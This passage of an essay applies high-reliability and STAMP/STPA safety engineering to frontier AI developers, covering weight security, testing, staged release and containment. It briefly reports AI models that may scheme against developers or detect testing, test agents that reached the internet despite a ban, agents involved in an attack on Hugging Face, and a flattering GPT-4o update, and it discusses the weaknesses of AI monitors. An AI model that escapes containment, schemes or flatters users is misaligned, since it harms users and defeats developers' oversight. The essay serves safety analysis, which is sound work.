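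But attackers can improve suddenly, as AISI found when both Astra models broke into its hardest network. Feedback is also poor, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A year without a known theft may mean that nobody stole the weights or that nobody noticed. One of Rochlin's criteria, which Roberts reprints, is that people notice and criticize any decline in service or safety almost immediately. A chatbot outage meets this criterion, but a theft of weights may not. The company also cannot learn from a first theft and do better next time, since it cannot get the weights back.

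The difficulty of security is one reason to doubt that developers can give strong assurances of safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to make such a case with high assurance because it is hard to achieve enough security and to deal with models that might scheme against their developers.

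### Training, testing and research

Engineers who run a large training job can predict its loss and see quickly if something has gone wrong. They get much less warning of problems with the model's behaviour. In an early experiment at OpenAI, somebody tidying the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the training encouraged whatever it should have discouraged. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text.

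The right to stop work may transfer better to training than to any other activity. Stopping a training run is usually as safe as aborting a carrier landing, because engineers regularly save copies of the model and can restart from one. The main loss is the time that chips sit idle. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alarms relies on this, and it does not require anyone to understand why the model misbehaved.

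However, large training runs are too rare for a clean record to be strong evidence of reliability. If a company completed six without a serious incident, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% per run.

Testing for dangerous capabilities meets the condition much less well, although every release depends on these tests. They become less informative as models improve, and models increasingly show signs of detecting that they are being tested. Developers also choose what to test somewhat informally. Mylius found that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. The tests may therefore cover only the dangers that participants thought of.

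Barkett and colleagues add that the same company usually sets the threshold for danger, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model. They compare this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. The comparison is a little harsh now that government institutes and outside groups test some models. But the developers control most of the access and expertise that those testers need.

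Schulman rightly excluded exploratory research from the theory, since there is little reason to run an experiment whose result is already known. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) nevertheless proposes a code of conduct for researchers that draws on the high-reliability literature. The code would open their work to public audits, outside criticism and exercises in which people try to make a system misbehave. The paper acknowledges that the theory is about how organizations work, and adopts mainly its emphasis on rigour. Such rules could make researchers' conclusions more trustworthy but would not make the experiments safer.

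Researchers who run unpredictable experiments need strict confinement. A virologist may not know how an experiment will turn out but can still know that the air filters work. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a research model that customers were not using, so a developer probably needs its strongest barriers around its least predictable work.

The weak activities also limit what the strong ones can achieve. Roberts worries that by studying subunits, the Berkeley team may have precisely solved the wrong problem. This worry is more serious for AI, because research feeds into training, and testers have to judge the result before other staff serve it to users. A carrier's cooks can make mistakes without endangering its aircraft, but if a developer's testers miss a dangerous ability, even an excellent serving team will deliver it to millions of people.

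### Changing fewer things at once

OpenAI tested the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o separately, but they caused problems when combined. Nobody could test every combination of a long list of changes, since even ten changes make 1,024 combinations. But engineers could add the ten one at a time and test the model after each, which takes only ten tests. If the behaviour gets worse, they know which addition triggered it, even if they do not know why. Some regulated manufacturers already employ engineers whose whole job is to check every proposed change, however small.

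At two weeks per test, testing ten changes one at a time would take 20 weeks, roughly twice the average gap between OpenAI's releases. This method also does not suit pretraining, since nobody will train a frontier model ten times to examine ten changes. It better suits the parts around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions. A developer could keep these fixed while introducing a new model, then change them later, much as Naval Reactors kept one type of reactor while it improved the fuel.

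Boeing's experience shows how small changes can mislead engineers. The company modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training. Barkett and colleagues describe how engineers added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down in rare situations. They gradually gave MCAS more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. On both flights that crashed, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Engineers who change one thing at a time therefore need to compare the latest version with the original as well, because each version can look only slightly different from the one before.

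Releasing all ten changes together might not put a competitor months ahead. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because people had to redo so much of the work, and made the design far less safe. In the model, attention to safety from the start saved both time and money, which surprised NASA's managers.

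The result probably applies to AI developers only in part, because it comes from a model built by advocates of safety engineering and because software is usually much cheaper to redo than a spacecraft. But hurrying can fail to save time, as when OpenAI had to withdraw its update within days.

### Staged release and repeated tests

A developer can also release a new version to a few users first. Suppose the version does serious harm in one conversation in 100,000. A trial of 300,000 conversations would include three such cases on average, and would have a 95% chance of including at least one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each of them had one conversation with the new version, there would be 5,000 cases. OpenAI could therefore have learned of the problem from a trial with 0.06% of its users. A trial with 1% of them would cause about 50 cases, far more than OpenAI would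 need to detect the problem.

A trial reveals a harm only if somebody recognizes it, though, and the users who tried the new GPT-4o liked its flattery. Somebody planning an attack may not be among the trial's users. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back if the trial was too short.

Staged release gathers new evidence quickly but does not make any of the old evidence apply to the new version. To raise carry-over, the developer has to repeat some of the same tests on every version and send the same requests to the old and new versions side by side, somewhat as the FAA did with its air traffic computers. If the two versions behave alike on some kind of request, the old record is more likely to apply to it. If they differ, staff know which kind of request to investigate. Running both versions roughly doubles the computing for those requests. The developer also has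 to keep some tests secret, or later models may learn them in training.

Barkett and colleagues object to carry-over in principle. They would treat earlier successful releases as precedent rather than proof, and require evidence of safety for each more capable generation that is independent of its predecessors' record. This amounts to setting r to zero in the carry-over formula. Boeing again illustrates their concern. Kroll and colleagues report that the company told regulators that the software's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, though the two differed in key ways.

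This rule is too strict to apply to everything. It would discard evidence about parts that have not changed and leave the developer with very little evidence about rare situations. It is right for any claim that a model is too weak to do damage, because evidence for that claim becomes outdated as models improve. In other cases, anyone who wants to reuse an old record could be required to explain what has stayed the same and why that is enough.

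A two-week trial would delay each new version by two weeks for most customers, who would keep using the old one until then. It need not reduce the number of versions a company releases in a year, because engineers can work on the next version during the trial. A competitor that skips the trial will still reach all its users sooner.

### Keeping failures small

La Porte and Consolini found that reliable organizations learned by trial and error as long as the trials were small. A developer could do the same by giving a new agent few permissions, a copy of the data instead of the original, and a time limit. It could then relax these limits as evidence accumulates.

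An AI developer could also rehearse its response to failures. Kroll and colleagues describe chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break part of a live service to practise repairing it. They also recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. This lets people raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Neither exercise requires much knowledge of how a model works. For example, a manager could secretly plant a misbehaving agent and time how long staff take to stop it. If staff caught 20 out of 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such agents, but the result would be better evidence than a written plan.

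But some failures do not appear in a small trial. OpenAI's July incident involved about 1,200 agents, and a trial with 20 might never have produced a message board. Going from 20 agents to more than 1,200 would take six doublings, with time after each to investigate anything odd. Some disasters also have no harmless small version. A company cannot let somebody steal a few of its weights, or publish part of a recipe for a weapon, as a trial.

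Competition is a more serious obstacle here than for staged release, because customers pay for agents that can do a lot without supervision, and a company that restricts its agents is selling a worse product. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that companies do too little of this because the careful company bears the burden while everybody shares the benefit. In experiments based on climate change, players who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was. AI developers do not know where theirs is either. Anthropic has noted that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. That policy is understandable for one company, but if every company adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

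Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for particular emergencies. Any that did not follow their plans could forfeit money. The penalty would probably matter more than the plans, and only a government could reliably collect it. Kroll and colleagues think companies can bind themselves when a failure costs them directly, as an outage does, but that otherwise the pressure has to come from outside. This seems right. A developer can adopt error budgets and staged release in its own interest, but it is unlikely to restrict its agents for long unless its competitors must too.

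### Designing for uncertainty

The remedies above would bring a developer somewhat closer to stability. Leveson instead assumes that most organizations must use technology they do not fully understand, and asks what they can still rule out.

In her approach, called STAMP, an accident happens when nobody enforces a safety constraint. One such constraint is that the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage cabinet is open. An engineer can install a switch that cuts the power whenever the door opens, without knowing who will open it or why. An equivalent constraint for AI is that an agent under test must never reach the internet. This constraint makes sense whatever the agent can do, so it does not have to change with every model version.

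Engineers find such constraints through a procedure called STPA, which Mylius describes in four stages. First, they list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these errors.

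OpenAI's handling of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 fits this scheme. On 27 June, staff did not give the command to stop. The tests stopped in early July, but OpenAI resumed them before anyone had explained what the agents were doing. An analyst could have listed both errors in May without predicting anything about message boards, though the list would also have contained many errors that never happened.

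Leveson and colleagues would rather remove a hazard than add devices to protect against it, and they rank backups among the least effective and most expensive protections. Backups work against random failures of separate parts, but not against a design error that affects them all, as with the space shuttle's two O-rings. This is a reason to be wary of using one AI model to monitor another, especially if both were trained similarly. Disconnecting a test computer from the internet is cruder, but it does not depend on the monitor being correct.

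The analysis itself takes fairly little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study was about keeping services running, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous models. A frontier developer may also release about two versions of its model in five months, but much of the analysis could remain valid because it describes people, permissions and commands, which need not change with each version. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the work, though the company would then rely on the technology it was trying to control.

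Competitors would probably gain little by skipping a study by two engineers. They could gain by ignoring its conclusions, since an agent without internet access is worse at many tasks. Leveson and colleagues respond that designers should look for the arrangement that needs the fewest compromises between safety and other goals. For instance, a developer could give an agent saved copies of the web pages it needs. When no such arrangement exists, the company has to decide how much usefulness to give up, and it can't determine that through analysis alone.

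Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for the hardest cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to list ways people could lose control of an AI system, but covers only a simple arrangement. It leaves systems with several AI agents, or with AI that alters its own training, for later work. Agents working together were central to the Hugging Face attack. Kroll and colleagues ask whether the method needs changing for technology that learns from examples instead of following written rules. They also fear that more detailed analyses will make people more likely to mistake passing them for being safe.

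A constraint is also only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. OpenAI had already decided that its test agents should not have access to the internet, but they reached it anyway.
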